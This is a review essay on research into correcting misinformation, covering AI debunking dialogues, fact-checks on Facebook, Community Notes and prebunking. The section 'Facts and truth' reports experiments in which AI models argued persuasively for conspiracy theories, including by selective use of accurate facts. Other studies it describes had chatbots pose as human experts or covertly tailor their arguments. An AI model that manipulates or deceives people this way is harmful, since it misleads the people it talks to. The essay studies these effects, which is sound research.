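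Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, a problem in most experiments on corrections. But the AI in the version without facts made the desired answer just as obvious. Rabb and colleagues made a similar check by simply telling some participants that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. This lowered belief by about 4 points compared with an unrelated conversation, while a debunking dialogue lowered it by 13.1 points. A wish to please the researchers could explain a drop of about 4 points, but it is unlikely to explain the additional 9 points from the debunking dialogue.

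### When friends and family agree

The second study in *Just the Facts* also asked participants, before the conversation, how many people close to them had ever said they agreed with the theory. They answered on a slider from none (0) to all (100). If a circle of fellow believers protects a false belief, the AI should have had less effect on people with high scores.

The conversations had somewhat less effect on participants whose circle shared their belief, but the difference could easily be chance. The estimated effect shrank by 0.065 points for each extra point on the slider, or 6.5 points between a circle where nobody agrees and one where everybody does. That is about half of the average effect of 13 points. The margin of error runs from a 19-point reduction, which would eliminate the effect, to a 6-point increase. Among participants who scored 80 or more, belief still fell by 7.3 points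 more than in the control group, a statistically clear difference.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the conversations work even for beliefs that a person's circle shares, and the 7.3 points support that conclusion. Their Bayesian analysis also favours no relationship over some relationship by about seven to one, although this ratio depends on how large a relationship the researchers considered plausible beforehand. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists, and their data are still consistent with friends and family halving the effect.

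The slider also measures agreement, while the identity view is about the penalties for changing one's mind. Everyone in a family may think that the CIA killed President Kennedy without caring whether a cousin stops believing it. In another family, doubting that an election was stolen may start a quarrel. Believers in both families could give the same answer on the slider. It would be better to ask people what they expect to happen if they change their mind.

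The importance of a belief to the believer had a clearer effect, at least in the 2024 experiments, where the conversations worked less well when people considered the theory important to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, and the margin of error extended almost to no effect. In the newer study, the effect was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This evidence comes closest to what the identity view predicts, although a belief can be important to someone for reasons unrelated to any group.

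The effect was also larger among people who trusted AI more. The researchers combined three experiments with 2,594 people, who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust went with an effect about 2.1 points larger. But even when trust was one standard deviation below average, belief fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group. Distrust weakened the effect of the AI's arguments, much as it weakens the effect of fact-checkers' warning labels, but it didn't cancel either effect.

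### Presenting the AI as a person or a partisan

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. An AI wrote the messages in both cases. The conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 10 points, and what participants were told made no measurable difference. If the conversations worked because people find it easier to back down in front of a machine, which cannot gloat or tell anyone, the same arguments should have done worse when they seemed to come from a person.

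The deception only partly worked. At the end, 45% of the expert group wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The conversations were still equally effective under both labels when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced belief more when participants thought it was human, the opposite of what they expected. The 554 British and American participants disliked COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Belief fell by about 13 points among those who thought they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, compared with about 7 among those who knew they were debating an AI. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral.

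This gap may be overstated. The researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of the human group, because those people doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the human group's average fall to about 9 points, close to the AI group's 7. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because people are warier of AI when health is at stake, or because people had become warier of AI by the time of the study.

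Labeling the AI as human helped in one of the two experiments and didn't hurt in either, so the AI's success doesn't depend on people believing they are talking to a machine. In principle, a person with the same arguments should do at least as well. But few people could produce those arguments, since nobody knows the evidence on every theory a stranger might bring up.

It is still easy to accept facts from a stranger whose politics are unknown. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closest to presenting the AI as a member of a political group. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Some first received a warning that the AI's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest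 version of the warning added true details about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the apparent bias reduced the effect by 28%. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34% gave it up completely without a warning and 22% did so with one. Kim's hostile settings halved the effect of unwelcome evidence, but some of the articles in those settings were insulting, while ChatGPT stayed polite.

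People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison see as a sign of motivated reasoning. If group loyalty were the motive, the warning should have had a larger effect on strong partisans, or on people whose party benefits from the misconception. The researchers found no clear sign of either, although the subgroups were small. Distrust of a one-sided source may be a better explanation.

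### Beliefs that belong to a party or a prejudice

Participants in the original experiments chose their own theory, and many chose one with little connection to a present-day group, such as a theory about the Kennedy assassination. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied a harder case. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 election.

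One version of the AI answered the person's own reasons for believing the claim. Another also had a summary of the person's values, and the researchers told it to fit its arguments to them without making this obvious. Both versions reduced belief, but the second did not work better. It should have if people resist facts because accepting them feels disloyal. In the experiment that tested both, belief that fraud had changed the result was 3.7 points out of 100 lower with the first version and 2.8 points lower with the second, compared with an AI that denied the claim without evidence. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

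These effects are small. In the second experiment, the version without values lowered participants' confidence in their own specific claim by 4.4 points, compared with a chat about pets. Participants came from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to be inattentive, but inattention cannot fully explain the small effects. In the 2024 research, the AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11 points in another Lucid sample.

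Party loyalty could explain the gap, but two results count against it. Republicans who believed most firmly in the fraud changed their views the most. And in the 2024 experiments, belief in fraud fell by 10.6 points among those who had picked it as their theory, about as much as belief in theories not tied to a party. Hopkins and colleagues' participants were older, with an average age of 56, and had not chosen the subject. Either difference might matter, and no experiment has yet separated their effects from that of partisanship.

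Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and tied to religious and ethnic identity, yet the 13.1-point effect that Rabb and colleagues found is close to the original results. The dialogues were less effective among the quarter of participants who believed such theories most strongly. On average, the dialogues did not change how favourably participants saw Jews, but they raised ratings by 7.3 points out of 100 among those who had started with an unfavourable view.

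### When few facts exist

An AI that relies on evidence to correct false beliefs should struggle when there is hardly any evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and after another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The public knew almost nothing about the first gunman's motives and only a little about the second's.

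The dialogues lowered belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 points after the first shooting and by 7.5 after the second, compared with an unrelated conversation. The researchers found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats, even though both events were intensely partisan. After the attempt on Trump, the AI used less evidence than it does against older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources.

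Other participants read a list of the known facts instead of talking to the AI, and the list lowered their belief by only about one point. The facts had considerably more effect when the AI used them, along with the gaps in what is known, to respond to what a person actually thought. This fits the view that ordinary corrections often fail because they address the wrong point. It also makes "just the facts" a slightly misleading summary of these experiments, since the AI always presented the facts as part of an argument.

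### Facts and truth

So far the AI has argued for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had it argue for conspiracy theories as well. Their participants named a theory they were unsure about, which put their average starting belief near the middle of the scale. The AI then argued either for or against the theory. The first three experiments used GPT-4o:

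| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without most of its safeguards, free to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was free to lie, it was about as good at creating a false belief as at removing one. Participants rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and as containing more information that was new to them. The truth's one advantage was that it produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

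People cannot check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation, so they judge the evidence by how it looks. Arguments based on evidence persuade people without any social tie, but so do arguments based on false evidence. To tell them apart, people need either independent knowledge or a trustworthy source. Trust in the messenger therefore still matters for whether people end up with true beliefs, even if it matters less for whether they change their minds.

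Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) describes research in which chatbots moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The bots that gave the most information were the most persuasive, but they were also prone to making false claims.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the AI failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In those conversations, belief fell by 14 points.

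In the remaining conversations, the AI still raised belief in the theory, but by less than before. It could do this without lying, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under this instruction, belief rose by about 5 points. Checking each claim separately is therefore not enough to show that an argument is honest.

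Corrections reversed the increase in belief. Right after the first experiment, participants who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Conditions were favorable, because the new belief was minutes old and nobody else had repeated it to them. Someone who had spent months among people who shared the belief might be harder to persuade.

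The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. How well an AI promotes falsehoods depends partly on its developer's choices.

### Choosing the conversation and going home afterwards

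Someone who thinks the group determines what its members believe can accept all of these results and still doubt that they matter much. In the experiments, believers are paid to talk to the AI alone, and no friend sees their answers. Outside an experiment, few would choose to spend eight minutes hearing that they are wrong. Those who did would then go back to people who share the belief, and might find it easier to share it again.

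The researchers largely agree with the first part. In the 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers will choose to talk to such a chatbot, and Rabb and colleagues say that getting people to engage is a central challenge. Even paid volunteers often quit partway through. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 43% of the AI group and 48% of the expert group did not finish. In Hopkins and colleagues' first experiment, which used a chat window, 15% of the Republicans whose reasons the AI answered dropped out, compared with 7% of those told only that they were wrong.

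Politics could make the problem worse. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about bias removed only part of the AI's effect, but they also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If party leaders persuade their supporters that chatbots are biased toward the other side, the main loss may come from supporters avoiding these conversations altogether.

The second part of the reply has less support. In the first 2024 experiment, participants went back to their ordinary lives for two months, presumably among the same friends, and on average the belief did not return. There could still be a difference, not visible in the average, between people whose friends shared the theory and people whose friends did not.

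The results for antisemitic theories were less durable. Average belief fell from 82 to 67 and had risen only to 70 about five weeks later. But belief in the control group had also fallen by then, and by the researchers' preferred method about half of the original change remained. Friends may have restored some of the belief, or people may have stopped thinking about the AI's arguments, as they do with ordinary fact-checks.

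Believers will also encounter new claims after the conversation ends. Two months after the first shooting, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Among participants who had debated their theory about the first attack, the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people were roughly half those among the others. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death found no effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. It is therefore uncertain whether debating one theory makes people less likely to believe new ones.

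Such conversations do not seem to teach people to judge new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news items from fake ones and discussed their answers with an AI. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had its help. When they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. The study had no comparison group without the AI, so tiredness or harder items could have caused some of the decline. But it found no sign of a lasting improvement in telling real news from fake, and without one, people would need to choose to talk to the AI again about the next falsehood.

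Private ratings also don't measure whether people would admit a change of mind to their friends, which matters if some beliefs signal group membership. The fourth experiment on promoting conspiracies offers a partial test, because participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22 points. Arguments for a theory had much less effect on posting, even with models that strongly raised belief.

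Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, the social setting discouraged people from spreading falsehoods here. But the posts were imaginary, and the participants had been unsure of the theories from the start. A committed believer whose friends would read the retraction has more to lose.

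## Interventions against false claims spread by people

In most experiments so far, researchers showed the correction to every participant. On a social media platform, someone has to notice a false claim, check it and publish the result while the claim is still spreading. Readers then decide whether to share it, delete it or argue about it where their friends can see. A correction's effect in use therefore depends on how many people it reaches, how quickly it appears and how other people react, as well as how well it persuades.

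### Fact-checks on Facebook

A researcher worked as a fact-checker at AFP, the French news agency that runs the world's largest fact-checking operation, for 18 months from December 2021. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that the researcher collected data on 944 hoaxes that the team considered. AFP left some of them unchecked because it could find no definitive evidence or had no time. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) uses these unchecked hoaxes as a comparison group.

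The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose people shared a hoax 2,000 times in the week before AFP checked it and 1,104 times in the week after. Hoaxes fade by themselves, so some of that fall would have happened without the fact-check. If shares of a similar, unchecked hoax fell 40%, from 1,000 to 600, the first hoax would have fallen to 1,200 shares at the same rate. It had 96 fewer than that, so the fact-check reduced sharing by 8%.

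The calculation assumes that both hoaxes would have faded equally fast without the fact-check. That would be wrong if, for example, editors preferred to check hoaxes that were about to spread widely. Cagé and colleagues therefore also compared individual posts within the stories that AFP had checked.

In one study, fact-checks reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%, and stories rated "False" accounted for the entire effect. When the news agency AFP rated a post false, Facebook's owner, Meta, labelled it, linked to the fact-check and showed the post to fewer people. The 8% therefore combines readers' reactions with the effect of Meta's software showing posts to fewer people, and Meta has not disclosed exactly how it reduced their reach. Fact-checks also more than doubled the deletion of posts, which users chose to do themselves.

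An earlier experiment by one of the same economists, Emeric Henry, produced a much larger figure. During the 2019 European election campaign, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, 2022) showed French Facebook users false statements by the far-right party Rassemblement National and let them share the statements on their own pages. Requiring some participants to read a fact-check reduced sharing by about 45%, as did giving others the choice to read one.

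The two figures differ mainly because they describe different people. Henry's participants saw the fact-check just before they decided whether to share. The AFP study counted everyone who spread a hoax, including people who never saw the fact-check. If a fact-check always cuts sharing by 45% among people who see it, an overall fall of 8% implies that about 18% of potential sharers saw it (0.08 / 0.45). The true proportion would be lower if Meta's software caused part of the fall.

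The 45% may not be entirely due to facts, either. Participants who could choose whether to read the fact-check shared as little as those who had to read it. Unless nearly all of them chose to read it, the offer itself must have discouraged some people from sharing, perhaps by reminding them that the statement might be false. Henry and colleagues also found that each extra click needed to share a statement substantially reduced sharing. Platforms can therefore slow the spread of falsehoods a little without persuading anyone, though extra clicks would presumably slow the spread of true stories too.

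### How Community Notes selects a note

Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X) under the name Birdwatch, gives the work of correction to ordinary users. A note appears in public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The process has five steps:

1. A contributor writes a note of up to 280 characters that explains what is misleading about a post. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings".
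2. Other contributors rate it as helpful or unhelpful.
3. An algorithm uses past ratings to place each rater on a scale, so that people who tend to disagree about notes are far apart. It does not ask anyone about their politics.
4. The algorithm estimates how much of the note's support comes from one end of the scale, and how much remains after allowing for that. If enough remains, X shows the note under the post.
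5. The algorithm repeats the calculation as new ratings arrive. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), a note can therefore lose its place after X has shown it.

The algorithm predicts each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, i_n is how helpful the note seems to people in general, f_u is the rater's position on the scale, and f_n is the note's leaning. Only i_n counts towards publication.

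As an invented example, suppose 80 left-leaning raters at −1 on the scale and 20 right-leaning raters at +1 judge two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ and i_u are zero:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | 0.7 |

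Note A has more support overall, but the formula attributes most of the difference between the two sides to the note's leaning (f_n = −0.4), which leaves it with 0.5. Note B has no leaning and keeps its full 0.7. Twitter originally used a simple majority, which would have favoured note A. It switched to the present rule in March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

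Community Notes shows a note only after some people on each side have rated it helpful. This should help if group identity makes people resist corrections, but it also lets either side block a note. Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that accurate notes on obvious falsehoods often stay hidden for this reason, even after thousands of ratings. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, who compete with Community Notes, but the objection follows from the rule itself. If a false claim has become a sign of loyalty to one party, that party's supporters are unlikely to rate the correction as helpful, so the system will tend to fail on the claims that divide people most.

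A single scale can also miss agreement between people who usually disagree. For example, two raters may hold the same position on the scale but disagree strongly about religion. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that when they agree on a note, the algorithm does not count this as agreement across a divide, and may not publish the note. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, is concerned about the reverse problem. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board warns that where ethnicity, language or caste divides people, a misleading note about a minority could win agreement among different parts of the majority.

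### What notes do to a post

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts on X between March and June 2023. Contributors had proposed notes for all of them, but only 6,757 had one published. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", an average of posts without a published note, weighted so that it gained views, likes and reposts at the same pace as the noted post until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from any gap that opened between the two afterwards.

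| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 gives about 0.25, so even without a note, only about a quarter of these posts' reposts would have come after the point when the note appeared. The French results show a similar gap. A correction cuts sharing by nearly half among people who see it in time, but by only about a tenth overall.

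Speed made an enormous difference:

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Posts that get a note quickly may differ from others in ways that exaggerate this pattern. Still, a note cannot prevent reposts made before it appears. Very late notes seemed to revive interest in old posts. Views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27.0% more, although likes and reposts still grew less than expected.

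The notes also shortened long chains of reposts by more than the overall fall in reposts would explain. People at the end of a long chain usually have no connection to the post's author. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that people closer to the author may share the author's beliefs or feel obliged to show support. If so, social ties weaken corrections, most of all among the author's own followers.

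Notes reduced later reposts more for right-leaning posts (55.1%) than for left-leaning posts (41.8%), even though earlier research had found Republicans less likely to rate notes as helpful.

People may stop sharing a post but still believe it. However, an internal analysis by X found that users who saw a note on a post agreed less with the post, which suggests that belief falls too.

### Delay and coverage

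The median delay between a post and its note was 18.1 hours, according to figures from Chuai and colleagues cited in *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026). Half of a post's reposts typically come within the first 6.25 hours. The rule itself causes part of the delay, because raters from both sides have to see the note before the algorithm can find agreement.

One remedy is to reuse notes, since people often repeat the same false claim. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026 and searched for them on Bluesky. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts. In 48% of these cases, X had published a note before the Bluesky post appeared, so in principle the post could have carried the correction when it was posted. Their automated system was right about 73% of the time when it attached a note to a post, so more than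 a quarter of its notes would have been misplaced, which is probably too many for a system that depends on people's trust.

Most proposed notes never appear. Mündges puts the share published on X at around 10%. In a submission to the Oversight Board, AFP (2025) cites a figure from Meta that 6% of the 15,000 notes its users wrote in the programme's first six months were published. Some unpublished notes are wrong or unnecessary, so the rate is low partly because the system screens out such notes. But *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites evidence that contributors whose notes rarely appear are more likely to stop taking part.

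### Meta's change of system

In January 2025, Meta announced it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they have created". But warning labels reduced belief in false claims even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, so how much people say they trust fact-checkers may not reliably predict whether a fact-check works.

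Indicator made the best available comparison of coverage, using posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram, which Meta owns, carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta answered that its programme is newer than X's, and that on a given day it labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did with fact-checks. Both sets of figures can be true if users write notes about different posts from those that AFP checks. Indicator is not neutral, because its coverage of Meta comes partly from a former head of the International Fact-Checking Network who helped to start Meta's fact-checking programme.

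Mündges compares the roughly 50,000 notes that Meta's users published in a year and a half with the more than 49 million pieces of content that Meta labeled with fact-checks in the European Union in 2025 alone. Most of those labels were copies. Once a fact-checker had rated a claim, Meta's software labeled duplicates, whereas contributors have to write and rate a new note for each post. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, yet software applied such verdicts to about 180 million pieces of content over that year. Meta could narrow the gap by copying notes in the same way, without bringing back fact-checkers.

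A note also does not limit how many people see a post, while a "false" rating did. Some people will prefer this because readers get more information and the platform suppresses nothing. But limiting a post's reach was the only part of the old system that worked without anyone reading the correction.

Meta's fact-checking programme continues outside the United States for now. Indicator reports that Meta renewed many contracts to the end of 2026, often for less money. In March 2026, the Oversight Board found that delays and the small number of community notes raised "serious doubts" about how far notes could address harmful misinformation, although it did not evaluate the American programme. Meta replied in *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it would partly follow the Board's advice on where to expand notes. In September it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards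 replacing fact-checkers there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Board objected, partly because notes often rely on fact-checks.

AFP, which has a financial interest, proposes combining fact-checks with notes by letting fact-checkers write notes that Meta would publish faster. It argues that the old labels worked about as well as notes, because Facebook users in the EU abandoned 60% of their attempts to share labelled content in early 2025. That figure overstates the labels' effect, since some people would have changed their minds anyway. The proposal would get notes published faster, but giving fact-checkers priority would weaken the requirement that both sides agree, which distinguishes notes from fact-checks.

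### Corrections from other users

On platforms without fact-checks and in private chat groups, other users may be the only people who can correct a claim. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested such corrections with 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants rated nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three experimental groups, four of the false posts each had a short comment from another user debunking it. In one of these groups, the comments also linked to a news organisation's fact-check.

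The corrections lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale. The largest effect, in India, was about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 15% for professional fact-checks in Porter and Wood's four-country study. Most of the effects could have been due to chance. The effects were smallest in Britain, possibly because participants there hardly believed the claims to begin with.

Adding a link to a fact-check made no clear difference, although participants could see its headline and the name of the news organisation that published it. This counts against the view that corrections would work better if they cited a respected source. It is weaker evidence on whether explanations help, because participants could not click on the link to read one.

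The comments also came from strangers, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a friend or relative. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues found that a minimal social tie made people more likely to reply to a correction, but found no sign that it made them more likely to believe it. A real friend might be more persuasive, but also has more to lose by starting an argument.

### A signal from one's own side

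Pretus, Van Bavel and colleagues tried to turn group loyalty against misinformation. In *The Misleading count*, they showed 1,709 Americans and 804 British people invented posts in which leaders of the participant's own party made inaccurate claims. Some posts had a count of people who had tagged the post as misleading, next to the usual count of likes. Half of the participants learned that the tags came from supporters of their own party, and the others that they came from users in general. The table shows how far each measure reduced the number of people likely to share a post:

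| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Official tag that blocks ordinary sharing | 34% |
| Misleading count from own party | 25% |
| Misleading count from users in general | 12% |
| Question asking whether the post is accurate | 5% (could be chance) |

The count worked about twice as well when it came from the participant's own party. This is good evidence that the opinion of one's group affects sharing, because the posts and counts were otherwise the same. Strong partisans responded too. However, counts from the participant's own party showed no advantage in Britain, where hostility between parties is lower, so the method may help mainly where politics is most divided.

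The official tag did even better, although it had no backing from anyone's party. That comparison is biased against the count, because the tag blocked the share button and participants had to say whether they would make the effort to spread the post another way. The researchers also tested the tag only in Britain and the accuracy question only in the United States.

A harder problem is that the researchers invented the counts. On a real platform, large numbers of party supporters would have to tag their own leaders' posts as misleading, and many would be reluctant to do so. They might instead tag true posts by the other side. Community Notes avoids that kind of abuse by requiring agreement before a note appears, but this delays the notes. The experiments also measured what people said they would share, not what they shared.

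### Teaching and canvassing

Teaching can change what a community expects of its members, as well as what one person knows. The political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan first tried a single lesson of about an hour, taught in people's homes in the Indian state of Bihar before the 2019 election. On average, the lesson did not make people better at recognising misinformation, and supporters of the governing party became worse at recognising falsehoods that favoured their party.

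In a later trial in the same state, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a government agency to teach teenagers a four-month course on health misinformation. The trial included about 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students who were offered the course became better at telling true claims from false ones, and they were still better at it four months after the course ended. They also did better on political claims, which the course had not covered, and their parents improved too.

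The parents' improvement suggests that families can spread what one member learns instead of protecting a false belief. But the course taught facts and skills as well as trying to change social norms, and it had official support and a regular class. The trial cannot show which of these mattered. The course was also much longer than the first lesson, and that alone may explain why it worked and the lesson did not.

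Deep canvassing relies more heavily on the relationship between two people. A canvasser visits a stranger and asks about their views without judging them, and the two exchange stories from their own lives. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested it on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Conversations in which canvassers only gave arguments had no effect. When they also exchanged stories, attitudes became less hostile for at least four months, though the effect was small (d = 0.08).

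This is nearly the reverse of the AI experiments, where facts mattered far more than rapport, probably because the outcomes were different. The AI argued about whether something had happened, while the canvassers tried to change people's feelings about a group and their views on how the law should treat it. Evidence can settle whether something happened, but people may already accept all the facts about a group and still hold the attitudes the canvassers want to change. The canvassing result therefore supports using social methods to change attitudes, but gives no reason to expect the same advantage when correcting a specific false belief.

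### Prebunking and accuracy prompts

Prebunking, which includes inoculation, comes before the false claim, so it avoids the problem of late corrections. One prebunking video can also cover many claims. An accuracy prompt only reminds people to consider whether something is true.

Both methods have done better in surveys than in ordinary use. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter accounts with advertisements showing either a 30-second video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated video. The manipulation video had worked well in earlier experiments, but they found no meaningful change in what people posted. In the first of the two campaigns, about 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sources in both groups.

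The result is weak evidence about the video's effect, because Twitter's privacy rules and the limits of the campaign meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted people could have seen it. If the video reduced the sharing of unreliable links by 10% among people who watched it, the average for the whole group would fall by only 0.75%. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that they could obtain statistically significant effects in opposite directions by changing how many hours before and after the campaign they compared. This is a reason to be careful with field studies that report an effect for one period not chosen in advance.

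Accuracy prompts, which ask people whether a claim is accurate, are inexpensive, but they can only help people who would recognise the falsehood if they stopped to think. Someone who believes that the other party stole an election will answer that the claim is accurate and share it. In *The Misleading count*, the prompt appeared on the post itself, where it should have been hard to miss, and still had no clear effect on partisan claims.

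### Removing the source

All these methods leave the false claim in place. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people see fewer such claims. The study had more than 15,000 volunteers, and Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of about half of them for three months around the 2020 presidential election. A source counted as untrustworthy if fact-checkers had caught it spreading misinformation at least twice.

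The change reduced exposure in people's feeds by about 70%. It had no measurable effect on any of ten outcomes on either platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and hostility between parties. The same was true of people who had seen the most content from these sources beforehand, although the estimates for them were less precise.

One reason is that most people saw little content from untrustworthy sources to begin with. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), it made up 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. On Facebook, 23% of users received about 80% of the exposure. In the experiment, average daily views of such content on Facebook fell by about 54%, from 5.6 to 2.6. The drop was smaller than 70%, presumably because people also saw this content outside their feeds.

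The result also fits Porter and Wood's finding that seeing a familiar false claim once more barely raised belief in it. By autumn 2020, most participants already had opinions about the candidates and had heard the main rumours. Removing three posts a day could not make them forget those rumours and gave them no reason to think the rumours were false. In terms of the three-group experiment, the trial varied exposure to false claims but did not test a correction.

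Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, reached a compatible conclusion without an experiment. They surveyed two panels of Americans repeatedly, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic, and tracked how long participants spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. Before each survey, they picked true and false stories that had been popular on social media.

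On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants averaged about 0.75 at telling the stories apart. They did not get significantly worse at this when they used any of the four platforms more. But time spent on a platform is a crude measure, since one person may spend an hour watching cooking videos and another an hour in a conspiracy group. The tracked participants were also volunteers. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with a partly different result, in which people who gave up Facebook knew less about current events but became slightly less likely to believe three false claims.

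### Supply and demand

Supply-side remedies reduce the misinformation people see by removing it, showing it to fewer people or penalising those who publish it. Demand-side remedies try to change what people want to believe or share. The exposure experiment is evidence that a modest clean-up of people's feeds will not change their beliefs within a few months. It also somewhat supports Mercier and Williams's view that people seek out falsehoods they find useful, because most exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow. These users could look for the same claims elsewhere.

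The supply of false claims still matters. Le Pen's misleading statements won her support, and reading falsehoods from the 2020 campaign made people more likely to believe them. A platform may gain more by slowing a new claim in its first hours than by removing one that everybody has heard. One supply-side remedy is weak, but demand-side remedies also have limits. Making people feel warmer towards the other party did not measurably change their sharing, and the course in Bihar took four months of teaching.

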